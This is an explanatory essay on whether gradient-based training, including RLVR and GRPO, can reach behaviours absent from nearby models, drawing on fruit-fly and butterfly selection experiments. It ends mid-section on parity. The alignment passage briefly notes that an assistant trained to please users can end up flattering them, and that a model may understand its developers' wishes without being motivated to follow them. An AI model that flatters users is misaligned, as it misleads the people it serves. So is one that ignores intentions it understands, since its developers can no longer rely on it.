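# Can gradient-based training reach a behaviour that no nearby model shows?

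## What it means for training to reach a behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The parameters determine the probabilities, so changing the model's behaviour means changing its parameters.

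Training changes them with the help of a score. Engineers usually work with a loss, a number that falls as the output improves. The loss varies smoothly with the parameters, so calculus gives its slope in every parameter at once, and this list of slopes is the gradient. One gradient step moves every parameter slightly downhill:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. A training run repeats the step many thousands of times. Each step uses the gradient at the current θ and no information about settings further away.

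Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result, called the base model or pretrained model, is the starting point for further training. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by text about an executive order, a gambling law and calendar trivia.

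Two kinds of further training matter here. In supervised training, someone supplies the desired output, and each step raises the probability p that the model gives it; the loss is −log p. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts, a program checks them, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, lists unit tests and exact matching among the usual checks.

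### Expressible, nearby, reachable

A behaviour is *expressible* if some setting of the network's parameters produces it. This depends only on the architecture. The *neighbourhood* of a model is the set of parameter settings within a small, specified distance of its current ones. A behaviour is *reachable* if training with a specified procedure, starting point and budget produces it with reasonable probability.

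A behaviour can be unreachable by training even when some setting of the model's parameters produces it. The usual example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have parameter settings that compute parity, but in practice training does not find them. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) also uses this example.

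The three qualifiers in the definition of "reachable" matter. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, ran RLVR on several small Qwen models with a sparse reward, given only when the output contained a chosen film quotation exactly. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation in 3.52% of samples before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10%, while Qwen3-8B, the largest of the set, stayed at 0%. But a copy of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had first trained on the quotation started at 42.8%, and the same kind of reward took it to 100%. So whether training reached the quotation depended on the starting point, even for the same architecture.

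Whether training reaches a behaviour also depends on the training budget. Qwen2-7B sat on a plateau for about 40 steps before it improved, so a run stopped at step 30 would have suggested that it could not learn the quotation. The training procedure matters too. When Clay and colleagues switched to a dense reward, which also gives credit for partial progress (here, a small edit distance to the quotation), Qwen3-1.7B climbed to nearly 50%. A claim that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model a skill is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reward, the starting model and the length of the run.

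### The argument from missing variation

The case for unreachable behaviours borrows from animal breeding. A breeder who selects for a trait with no heritable variation gets nowhere, as geneticists found when they tried to breed fruit flies with a consistent difference between left and right. Carried over to neural networks, the argument runs:

1. Selection can only favour variants that exist.
2. Gradient training only compares nearby variants of the current model.
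3. No nearby variant has the property.
4. So gradient training cannot reach the property.

*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) presents a version of this picture in which random initialisation supplies an abundant pool of weight patterns and gradient descent is the selective force that amplifies the useful ones. In this account, nothing regenerates the variation afterwards, which the paper connects with networks' tendency to lose old knowledge when they learn something new.

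Premise 2 has firmer support than an analogy. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows analytically that a procedure that mutates the parameters at random, and accepts or rejects each mutation according to its effect on the loss, follows dynamics equivalent to noisy gradient descent. Training is therefore close to a local selection process.

But in the strictest version of that procedure, a mutation survives as long as the loss does not rise, whether or not the mutant has the property the trainer ultimately wants. A network that gives the right answer once in a million attempts has a loss of 13.8 on that answer. A mutant with a loss of 13.7 survives, although nobody testing the two side by side would notice any difference. Gradient-based training likewise needs a slope in the loss, but no nearby model has to have the property already.

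The set of nearby models also changes during training. After one step, the current model has some neighbours that were out of range before, and after a thousand steps it may share none with the original model. Premise 3 can therefore be true of the first model in a run and false of the last. This seems to be the main weakness of using a fixed initial pool to describe a whole run, because the pool contains only models near the starting weights, while each step depends on the models near the current weights.

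### One logit, two gradients

A model with a single parameter is enough to see how much this matters. Let z, a logit (an unbounded number that a formula turns into a probability), set the chance of the desired output:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If p starts at 0.000001, z starts at about −13.8. If the neighbourhood is everything within a distance of 1, the best neighbour succeeds 2.7 times in a million. A tester who drew a thousand outputs from it would almost certainly see only failures, so premise 3 holds by any ordinary test.

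Supervised training climbs log p. The slope of log p in z is 1 − p, which at the start is 0.999999, nearly as steep as it can ever be. To get a travel time, take the idealisation of gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and z moves at a speed equal to the slope. Integrating dz/dt = 1 − p from z₀ = −13.8 to z₁ = 0, where p = 0.5, gives

t = (z₁ − z₀) + (e^(z₁) − e^(z₀)) ≈ 13.8 + 1 ≈ 15.

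Now pay a reward of 1 for the desired output and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is p itself, and its slope in z is p(1 − p), about 0.000001 at the start. The same integration gives

t = (e^(−z₀) − e^(−z₁)) + 2(z₁ − z₀) + (e^(z₁) − e^(z₀)) ≈ 1,000,000.

The first doubling, from one success in a million to two in a million, takes half of those million units. Supervised training takes about 0.7 units to achieve the same doubling.

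With exact gradients and unlimited time, supervised training and expected-reward training both reach the behaviour, so the argument's conclusion is false for both. With a budget of 1,000 units, supervised training still reaches it but expected-reward training barely moves from its starting point, even though the neighbourhood is the same for both.

The factor between the two slopes holds generally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) starts from the identity ∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p, which means that for any one problem the two gradients point the same way and differ in length by a factor of 1/p. A trainer could cancel this difference by raising the learning rate if there were only one problem, but no single learning rate does so for many problems of different difficulty. Under expected reward, the problems with tiny p have almost no effect on how the parameters change.

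Tajwar and colleagues also tested this on image classification, where both kinds of training are possible. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, once with the ordinary supervised loss and once with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for maximising expected reward. The reward was 1 for a correct class and 0 otherwise. The supervised run improved steadily, but the REINFORCE run made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of samples per image. The architecture and the task were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the failure.

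However, the one-logit model makes supervised training look more capable than it is in two ways. First, someone must already have the desired output to train on. Second, a real network shares its parameters among all inputs, so raising the probability of the answers in a training set does not guarantee that the network learns the rule behind them, and parity is one rule it can fail to learn.

### When the slope has to come from samples

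In RLVR, the trainer can't compute p(1 − p) directly, because that would require listing every output the language model might produce and adding up the probabilities of the good ones, so it estimates from sampled attempts. Plain REINFORCE multiplies each attempt's reward by the gradient of that attempt's log-probability and averages the products. In the one-logit model, a sampled success contributes 1 − p, the same push a supervised example gives, and a failure contributes nothing because its reward is 0. Supervised training gets this push every time, while REINFORCE gets it once in a million attempts, which accounts for the whole difference between 15 and 1,000,000.

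The smooth improvement in the formula is an average over long periods without progress and rare jumps. If no attempt succeeds, the estimated gradient does not push the model toward the target behaviour, whatever the true gradient is.

The widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) makes this all-or-nothing character easy to see. For each problem it samples a group, a set of attempts at that problem, and compares their rewards with the group's own average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the advantage, the number that sets how strongly attempt i pushes the parameters and in which direction:

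A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. The update makes the success more likely and the failures slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. The same happens if all 16 succeed.

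A stronger version of the breeder's argument applies here. RLVR compares attempts by one model, rather than the slightly altered models in premise 2, and it needs those attempts to differ in reward. If every attempt at a problem fails under a sparse reward, there is no variation for the update to select. Even then, updates from other problems change the shared parameters and may raise p on this one.

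*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) gives the chance that a group of N independent attempts is mixed (contains both successes and failures), and hence informative, as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For N = 16 and p = 0.000001, this is about 16 in a million.

Dividing by the standard deviation does favour rare successes. Tajwar and colleagues calculate that, averaged over the sampling, GRPO multiplies the slope of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which lies between the factor of 1 for expected reward and the 1/p of supervised training. In the one-logit model this weight would shorten the climb from 1,000,000 units to about 2,000. But that holds only for groups large enough to contain successes, because reweighting cannot make up for successes that were never sampled. With groups of 16, the advantages above give an initial gain of about fourfold, while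 the formula gives a thousandfold. Their method, MaxRL, averages over the successful attempts only and comes closer to the supervised gradient as the number of samples grows, but for very small p its gain is capped at roughly the number of attempts in the group.

Practitioners mostly respond by dropping the uninformative problems. According to Lambert, many teams sample each problem beforehand, for example 16 times, and keep those that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that filters during the run. The system discards every group of attempts that is all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Adding this step raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The batch held 512 problems with 16 attempts each. If every problem had p =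 0.000001, filling one batch would take about 500 million attempts. In a real run, easier problems fill the batch instead. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects to this because, with a fixed group size, the hard problems yield no signal and drop out, and training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty.

Training can miss a rare behaviour even when the problem yields plenty of signal. Suppose half of all attempts at a problem succeed, but only 1% use an unusual method. The formula of Plyusov and colleagues gives a group of 8 attempts a 92% chance of producing an update without containing the unusual method. The chance falls to 8% for groups of 256. It is 49% for groups of 2, because often both attempts succeed or both fail, which produces no update. The same researchers also show, in a simplified model of a single update, that correct answers missing from the group can lose probability even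 as the total probability of correct answers rises.

Dense rewards address this problem directly, because failed attempts that earn different amounts of partial credit still get different rewards. Clay and colleagues tested this on one AIME 2025 problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved it about 4% of the time before training. Training with a sparse reward raised this to about 10%, while a dense reward, which gave partial credit for five components of a correct solution, raised it to 92%. They read this as evidence that RLVR can teach behaviours with vanishing support in the base model. The result shows less than that, because 4% is not vanishing support and whoever wrote the five components already knew how to solve the problem. They also trained a version of the model away from the answer until its success rate fell to 0%. It stayed at 0% under both rewards, though it did learn to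 earn partial credit under the dense one.

### pass@k

Whether RLVR has anything to work with thus depends on how often the starting model succeeds, and the standard measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

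The formula applies to each problem separately, so averaging p over a test set first gives wrong answers. For example, if half the problems have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0, the true average pass@16 is 49%, but putting the mean p of 0.1 into the formula gives 81%.

| Success probability p | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14.9% | about 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.997% | about 100% |
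| 0.1 | 81.5% | about 100% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 99.997% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 64% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

A model with p = 0.001 looks fairly capable at pass@1,024, but only about one in 63 of its GRPO groups is mixed. A high pass@k at large k shows that successes exist, but not that they occur often enough to train on.

Tajwar and colleagues show that the gradient of log p equals the sum, over all k from 1 upward, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. Expected-reward training uses only the k = 1 term, which is the gradient of p. When p is small, the other terms make up most of the gradient of log p.

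If k independent attempts all fail, p is probably below 3/k (at 95% confidence), but it may not be zero. Clay and colleagues measured a rate of 0% for Qwen3-8B on the film quotation from 10,000 samples, so the true rate could have been as high as 3 in 10,000. Sometimes the checker causes the zero. When a run's reward stays at zero, Verma advises looking at the variance within groups and at the code that extracts the answer from the model's output.

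## Breeding fruit flies for a left-right difference

Breeders predict how far a trait will move in one generation with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population. The response R is the mean of the next generation minus the mean of the current one. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variation in the population due to additive genetic differences. These differences come from gene variants whose effects add up, so parents pass the effects on predictably.

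Suppose the flies in a population have 20 bristles on average and the breeder chooses parents that average 24, so that S = 4. With a heritability of 0.5, the offspring average 22. With a heritability of 0.003, they average 20.012, and nobody counting bristles would notice a change. The flies in the second case may differ from one another just as much as those in the first, but nearly all their differences come from causes that aren't inherited, such as accidents of development, so choosing parents with more bristles barely changes the next generation.

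Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, set out the version for several traits at once, the Lande equation:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the changes in the trait means after one generation. The selection gradient β lists the slope of log mean fitness with respect to each trait mean, so it points in the direction that selection favours most. The matrix G has the genetic variance of each trait on its diagonal and the genetic covariances between traits off the diagonal.

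If the lengths of the left and right wings each have a genetic variance of 1, and the genetic correlation between them is r, then selection for longer wings on both sides, β = (1, 1), lengthens each wing by 1 + r. Selection for a longer left wing and a shorter right one, β = (1, −1), lengthens the left and shortens the right by 1 − r. If r is 0.9, the first response is 19 times the second. If r is 1, the second response is zero, even though selection on either wing alone would still change its length. The genetic variance in each trait therefore matters less than the genetic variance in the direction of selection.

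The Lande equation also has the same form as a gradient step, with G in the place of the learning rate η.

### Fifteen generations, four lines

A left-right difference is the best-known candidate for a direction with no genetic variance. Carter, Osborne and Houle (2009), in *Heritability of Directional Asymmetry in Drosophila melanogaster*, tried to breed for one in the common laboratory fruit fly. A population has directional asymmetry when the same side is consistently larger or placed differently. If half the flies are lopsided to the left and half to the right, the population has no directional asymmetry.

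They bred for a left-right difference in the position of the posterior crossvein, a short vein in the wing. For each wing, they averaged the distances from the two ends of this vein to the end of a long vein called L4, then subtracted the right wing's average from the left's. They started with two populations, one from Tallahassee, Florida, and one from central Illinois. Each population combined 30 lines, and each of those lines descended from a single wild-caught female. From each population they bred one line for a shift to the left and one for a shift to the right. In each of 15 generations, they measured 50 flies of each sex per line, kept 15, and mated these at random.

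None of the four lines responded significantly to selection. The realised heritability, which is the slope of the accumulated response against the accumulated selection differential, was 0.003 with a standard error of 0.005. Carter and colleagues put the upper bound at 1.4%, with 95% confidence, though no experiment of this kind can show that the heritability is exactly zero.

Choosing the most extreme 15 of 50 flies from a bell curve puts the parents about 1.1 standard deviations from the mean, so 15 generations accumulate a selection differential of about 17 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.25, the population would move by more than 4 standard deviations. At the upper bound of 0.014, it would move by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and at the best estimate of 0.003, by about a twentieth.

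The experiment was probably not too small to produce a response, because the same researchers had used the same population sizes and selected the same fraction of flies as parents for other wing-vein traits, in unpublished work, and got large responses that continued for over 20 generations. Measurement error is harder to rule out. Asymmetry is a small difference between two distances, and its spread was less than half that of the crossvein position itself, so errors in measuring the wings make up a larger share of that spread. The heritability of the flies' real asymmetry could therefore be somewhat higher than the figure for the measured asymmetry, but not by enough to match that of an ordinary trait.

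### Five earlier attempts

Carter and colleagues found only five earlier selection experiments on directional asymmetry, all in fruit flies. Three of them produced no convincing response:

- Purnell and Thompson (1973) selected for which wing a fly folds on top when it rests. After 15 generations the average heritability was −5.8%, not significantly different from zero. The experimenters did claim a response in the early generations, but Carter and colleagues think they picked the time window after seeing the data.
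- Coyne (1987) selected for a larger left or right eye over 30 generations, in flies with a mutation that shrinks the eyes and makes them uneven. The only line whose ratio of left-eyed to right-eyed flies departed significantly from even was an unselected control.
- Tuinstra and colleagues (1990) selected on the difference between left and right bristle numbers for 12 generations and got heritabilities slightly below zero, with standard errors of 0.105 and 0.175. Severe infertility ended the experiment, which suggests inbreeding, and inbreeding would itself have removed variation.

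In the oldest experiment, Maynard Smith and Sondhi (1960) worked with the fly *Drosophila subobscura*, which can have up to three ocelli (simple eyes on top of the head), one at the front and a pair behind. They bred from flies that had the front ocellus and the left rear one but lacked the right rear one. After 12 generations this pattern was three times as common, but almost all of the increase came from the front ocellus appearing more often. Among the flies with a single rear ocellus, it was still on the left about half the time. Selection made the front ocellus more common because that trait had heritable variation, but there was no heritable variation in which side a single rear ocellus was on.

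The exception is an experiment by Beardmore, who selected flies for 50 generations on the ratio of left to right bristles on the side of the thorax. His two lines diverged significantly (P = 0.03), and he estimated a heritability of 3.6%. Carter and colleagues doubt this result for several reasons. To estimate heritability, Beardmore arbitrarily assumed that the effective selection was half of what he had imposed. His unselected control line resembled the line selected for a lower ratio. And when two flies had the same ratio, he kept the one with fewer bristles in total, which could inflate the ratio without any change in handedness. One extra bristle on the left gives a ratio of 10/9 = 1.11 in a fly with many bristles but 5/4 = 1.25 in one with few. Beardmore did not report whether the total fell. It seems fair to treat the result as unconfirmed, and even if correct, a heritability of 3.6%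 is very low.

### Why biologists find this odd

Almost every other feature of an animal's form responds to artificial selection, and directional asymmetry did evolve many times in nature. The narwhal's tusk is an enlarged left tooth, flounders have both eyes on one side, and males of the fly species *Erebomyia exalloptera* have conspicuously different left and right wings. In a review of over 100 papers on insects, about a third of the species had a significant asymmetry in wing size, though the average was under 1% of the wing. Even the flies in the 2009 experiment had a rightward bias in the crossvein of about half a micrometre, or 0.3% of the distance measured. Carter and colleagues detected it only because they measured 6,400 animals.

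That tiny bias rules out the oldest explanation, that a fly's development cannot distinguish left from right. If it couldn't, the crossveins would show no average bias to the right.

Carter and colleagues instead favour a "small target" explanation. Variants that shift a paired structure to one side can exist, but so few places in the genome can produce them that a given population is unlikely to contain any. Single genes can affect left and right, since mutations in a gene for one form of myosin, a motor protein, reverse the handedness of the fly's gut and genitalia. Suppose that one egg or sperm in a million carries a suitable new mutation. A line of 100 measured flies per generation draws on 3,000 eggs and sperm over 15 generations, so its chance of ever containing the mutation is about 0.3%. Wild species have far larger populations and far more time, so on this account they could evolve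 a trait that a laboratory experiment would be very unlikely to produce.

Richard Palmer, a biologist who studies asymmetry, thinks that directional asymmetry evolves more easily from antisymmetry than from symmetry. In antisymmetry, most individuals are clearly lopsided but the favoured side is random. Palmer compared related species and found that the ancestors of conspicuously one-sided animals were antisymmetric almost as often as symmetric, even though antisymmetry is rare overall. If he is right, a breeder who selects directly for a leftward shift in a symmetric animal skips the step that makes the variation available.

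Fruit flies do have heritable variation in how lopsided they are. *Family-based selection* (Lall, Milton and de Bivort, 2025) discusses flies turning left or right in a maze. Some flies strongly prefer one side, but the mean is 50–50 in every genetic background tested. The spread around that mean is heritable and differs a great deal between inbred lines. In the paper's simulations, selecting whole families for a wider spread achieved three quarters of the eventual response by about generation 6. *Individual, but not population asymmetries, are modulated by social environment and genotype* (Versace, Caffini and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in flies from five inbred strains, filmed circling in small arenas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strength of a fly's own bias was 0.34, while the signed average across all flies was 0.0015. Strains differed in the strength of individual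 biases but not in the population's lean.

Carter and colleagues also bred flies with larger random asymmetries, in a separate 43-generation experiment. None of these experiments included the natural test of Palmer's idea, which is whether such a population would then respond to selection for left over right.

There are also some signs of genetic variation that a selection experiment could miss. Hybrids between two fly species have much larger directional asymmetries than their parents, and the size of the asymmetry differs between families. In another experiment, selection on wing shape changed the asymmetry in the same direction whichever way the experimenters selected the shape. Genes can affect a trait in combinations that offspring do not inherit intact, and h² does not include that sort of variation.

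### Two eyespots on a butterfly

Selection can produce trait values that no member of the starting population had, provided there is genetic variance in the right direction. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, showed both that selection can do this and that it depends on such variance, in a single species, the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*.

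The butterfly's wings carry rows of eyespots, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. Allen and colleagues chose pairs of eyespots and selected on their size in some lines and on their colour composition (the relative widths of black and gold) in others. They selected some lines to change both eyespots of a pair in the same direction and others to change them in opposite directions, for example to make one larger and the other smaller. Before selection, the correlations between paired eyespots were similar for size and colour. The phenotypic correlations, which are between the measured traits, were 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour, and the genetic correlations were 0.58 and 0.68.

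After 10 generations, selecting both eyespots in the same direction had moved size by about 4 to 6 standard deviations and colour by about 2 to 3, both well outside the original range. Selecting for opposite sizes also worked, producing combinations of large and small eyespots that no butterfly in the starting population had, but selecting for opposite colours produced no new combinations. The table gives the response per unit of accumulated selection differential, as a range over the selected lines and both eyespots.

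| Character | Both eyespots pushed the same way | Eyespots pushed apart |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29–0.37 | 0.20–0.44 |
| Colour composition | 0.10–0.19 | 0.002–0.04 |

Allen and colleagues explain the difference by how an eyespot develops. Cells at its centre release a signal that spreads outwards, and the strength of the signal largely sets the eyespot's size. Each centre has its own genetic controls. The colours depend on how strong the signal must be for surrounding cells to make black or gold pigment, and these thresholds seem to be shared across a whole region of the wing. Allen and colleagues supported this by wounding the wings of pupae at a spot that normally has no eyespot. The damage induced one, and it was blacker in the lines bred for black and golder in the lines bred for gold, although nobody had selected on that part of the wing. If two eyespots share a threshold, a gene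 variant that changes the threshold can't make one blacker and the other golder. The colour differences between eyespots on the same wing in the starting population would then be developmental accidents.

They also argue that the starting correlations could not have predicted the failure, because these were so similar for size and colour. This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. If the two eyespots of a pair vary equally, the Lande equation predicts how much faster a shared change should go than an opposite one, per unit of selection:

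[(1 + r_G)/(1 − r_G)] × [(1 − r_P)/(1 + r_P)]

Here r_G is the genetic correlation and r_P is the phenotypic correlation. For size, the formula predicts a ratio of 1.2, and the observed ratio is about 1.0 when the rates in each group of lines are averaged. For colour, it predicts 2.1, but the observed ratio is about 6. However, the genetic correlation for colour has a standard error of 0.15, and a true value of 0.87 instead of 0.68 would predict the observed ratio almost exactly. So the true G matrix may predict the result for colour, with the estimate too imprecise to show this. The developmental explanation would then account for the high genetic correlation and would not be an alternative to the genetic explanation.

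### A trait that was missing at 10% humidity

*Drosophila birchii* is a fly from the rainforests of Australia, where dry air is a serious threat. Hoffmann, Hallas and colleagues (2003), in *Low potential for climatic stress adaptation in a rainforest Drosophila species*, selected intensely for greater drought resistance in its most resistant population. After over 30 generations, resistance had not increased. Comparisons of parents with offspring also showed little heritable variation for the trait, although the population had plenty of genetic variation in body form and in the DNA markers they checked. Kellermann, van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2006), in *Very low additive genetic variance and evolutionary potential in multiple populations*, extended the finding to several populations of two rainforest species. Laboratory fruit flies, by contrast, evolve resistance to drying out quite readily.

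These tests all used extremely dry air, below 10% relative humidity. Two of Kellermann's co-authors repeated the work at 35%, closer to what climate projections imply for the flies' habitat. In *Is adaptation to climate change really constrained in niche specialists?* (van Heerwaarden and Sgrò, 2014), both rainforest species tested evolved significantly greater resistance. Zimmer (2014) reported in *The New York Times* that the flies still died after 12 hours on average, but that some families consistently lasted longer than others, and that one species survived 23% longer after five generations of selection.

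So the claim that *D. birchii* had no variation for drought resistance held at 10% humidity but not at 35%. Both findings can be right, because the later results hint that different genes matter at the two humidities. If so, "drought resistance" covers two traits that overlap only partly, and a fly bred to last longer at 35% may do no better at 10%. Hoffmann told Zimmer that his original warning still stood, since the flies might not evolve fast enough to keep pace with the climate.

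A test can also hide variation in the trait it is meant to measure. Santos, Castañeda and Rezende (2012), in *Keeping pace with climate change*, simulated selection for heat tolerance, in which the experimenter warms flies gradually and keeps those that collapse last. The simulated flies' true upper temperature limit had a heritability of 0.25. But flies can also collapse by chance before reaching their limit, and slow warming gives them more time to do so. The experimenter would have measured a heritability of 0.145 with fast warming and 0.098 with slow warming. After 50 generations, the true limit had risen by 3 °C under both procedures. The temperature of collapse had risen by 2.5 °C in the fast test but only 1.2 °C in the slow one, which therefore hid more than half of the gain.

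When someone trains a model on a single pass-or-fail task, the task may be too hard for existing differences to affect the result, in which case easier tasks can sometimes provide a signal. Alternatively, the score may be too noisy to show differences that training is already using.

### When selection amounts to gradient descent

All of this bears on neural networks only if gradient training resembles breeding closely enough. A simple model shows where the resemblance comes from. A parent with genome θ has two offspring, θ + m₁ and θ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are random mutations. One offspring survives to become the next parent. Let f be fitness, and let the first offspring survive with probability

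1/(1 + e^(−k(f₁ − f₂)))

where k is the strength of selection. If the mutations are tiny, the difference in fitness is approximately ∇f · d, with d = m₁ − m₂, and the survival probability is approximately 1/2 + (k/4)(∇f · d). A mutation sideways to the slope is as likely to go one way as the other and survives equally often in both cases, so the sideways parts cancel on average. The uphill parts do not cancel, because uphill mutants survive more often. If s² is the variance of a mutation in each coordinate, the average change in one generation is

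E[Δθ] = (k s²/2) ∇f

This is a gradient step with a learning rate of k s²/2. The derivation needs six conditions:

1. The fitness function stays the same throughout.
2. The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population consists of one parent and its two offspring.
6. Genomes do not mix through sex or any other exchange.

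Fruit flies violate all of these conditions to some degree, but the result can hold without several of them. A larger population behaves similarly if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. Larger mutations make the slope approximate instead of exact. Sexual reproduction is also compatible with the result if the whole population eventually interbreeds and a mutation's effect on fitness does not depend on the other flies. If fitness does depend on them, the process looks more like self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself.

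The third condition, that mutations are equally likely in all directions, is the most informative one to relax. If mutations instead have a covariance matrix M, the average step becomes (k/2)M∇f, which is the Lande equation with M in place of G. There is then no progress in a direction in which mutations never vary, however steep the fitness slope.

The equivalence holds only for the average step. In a network with a billion parameters, a random mutation is almost perpendicular to the gradient, with the cosine of the angle between them typically around 0.00003. Nearly all the movement from mutation and selection would therefore be in directions that do not help. Following a computed gradient avoids this and takes far less computation.

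### No population, no culling

Some people reject the comparison outright because selection involves a pool of varied candidates, only some of which survive, whereas gradient descent has one model and discards nothing. This objection seems right as a description of what the computer does. One can reply that each step "selects" among all the small moves the model could make, but this stretches the word.

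The argument from missing variation does not need a population, though. It needs something that plays the part of G, and a network has that. Let f now stand for the list of a model's outputs on some set of inputs, and let J be the table of slopes of every output in every parameter. By the chain rule, one small gradient step changes the outputs by approximately

Δf ≈ −η JJᵀ ∇_f L

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped and ∇_f L is the slope of the loss in the outputs. The matrix JJᵀ, which theorists call the neural tangent kernel, stands where G stands in the Lande equation. It also has a direct interpretation in terms of nearby models. If someone makes many copies of the model and adds a little random noise of variance s² to every parameter, the outputs of the copies vary with covariance s²JJᵀ. So if the copies do not vary in some direction, to a first approximation, a gradient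 step will not move the model in that direction either.

Anyone making the argument therefore has to show that nearby models don't vary in the direction of the behaviour, not just that none of them shows it. No butterfly in the starting population had the combinations of large and small eyespots that Allen and colleagues bred, but the butterflies had enough heritable variation in that direction for selection to produce those combinations.

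Unlike a network, a laboratory population also has a largely fixed stock of variation to use up. The simulated flies of Santos and colleagues stopped improving once every helpful variant had spread to all of them. In a network, J changes along with the parameters, so two outputs that move together at the start of training may stop doing so later.

Reinforcement learning from sampled attempts also differs from breeding in what gets passed on. The flies in the crossvein experiment differed in asymmetry, so there was always a best 15 to choose, but the chosen flies' greater asymmetry was not genetic. When a language model samples a correct answer, the update makes that answer more likely, even if the model reached it by luck. But the model may not learn the rule that makes the answer right, as can happen with parity. The counterpart of h² is then how much of the improvement on rewarded attempts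 carries over to problems the model has not seen.

### The dog breeder's case for optimism

Breeding also appears in arguments about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Pessimists often argue that natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception, so we should not expect a trained system to care about what its training rewarded. One reply is that training is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. A breeder decides which environments the animals face and which behaviours are rewarded, as does a developer who picks the training text and designs the rewards.

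Dogs make the comparison look encouraging. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Another part of the argument is that gradient descent is finer-grained than breeding, since it adjusts every parameter on every example, and that language models can already represent ideas such as human welfare, which no dog's genome encodes. Human brains have built-in rewards for some kinds of cruelty and cheating, whereas developers can choose what to reward. They might even be able to train a model to behave more ethically than any human.

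Proponents do not claim this settles the matter. A superintelligent dog might remake the world to suit dogs. A model can understand what its developers want without being motivated to do it. Developers also sometimes reward the wrong thing, as when they train an assistant to please its users and end up with one that flatters them.

The fly experiments bear on the step from "developers can reward whatever they choose" to "developers can get whatever they reward". Choosing the reward fixes β, the direction of selection, but the response also depends on G, which the breeder does not choose. Carter and colleagues had complete control over which flies became parents and selected in both directions in two populations, but they got no response. Dog breeding succeeded because the ancestors of dogs already differed heritably in tameness, or because new variants arose over thousands of years. It is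 also a poor basis for generalising, because people remember the breeds that exist and not the attempts that failed.

Developers can reasonably assume that a model already varies in much of the behaviour they want to change. A model trained on human writing can produce patient answers and cruel ones, honest answers and evasive ones, often enough for a reward to favour one kind over the other. The assumption is less safe for behaviour more ethical than any human's. Supervised training would need examples of it, and a reward helps only if the model sometimes produces it and the grader, human or automated, can recognise it. If the reward combines a trait the model can vary with one it cannot, or a trait the grader can detect with one it cannot, training may well change only the first. This happened with the flies with three ocelli, where the selected pattern became three times as common but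 the handedness did not change.

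## Parity and long multiplication in transformers

Anyone can work out part of the difficulty with parity on paper, whereas Carter and colleagues had to breed flies for 15 generations to find out that a left-right difference would not respond to selection.

The string 1011 contains three ones, an odd number. Changing any one of its four bits gives 0011, 1111, 1001 or 1010, all of which contain an even number of ones. The sensitivity of a function on a given input is the number of single-bit changes that would change the output, so parity has sensitivity 4 on 1011. In general, the parity of n bits has sensitivity n on every input, which is the maximum because there are only n bits to change. A function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1.

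### Why a partly correct guess earns nothing

Learning theorists usually study a version of the problem in which the learner doesn't know which bits determine the answer. Suppose the target is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3 in a four-bit string, and the learner's current guess is the parity of bits 1 and 2. The guess is right only when bit 3 is 0, which is true of half of all strings. Using bit 4 alone as the guess is also right half the time, even though bit 4 has no effect on the answer. A learner who has found two of the three bits therefore scores no better than one who has found none.

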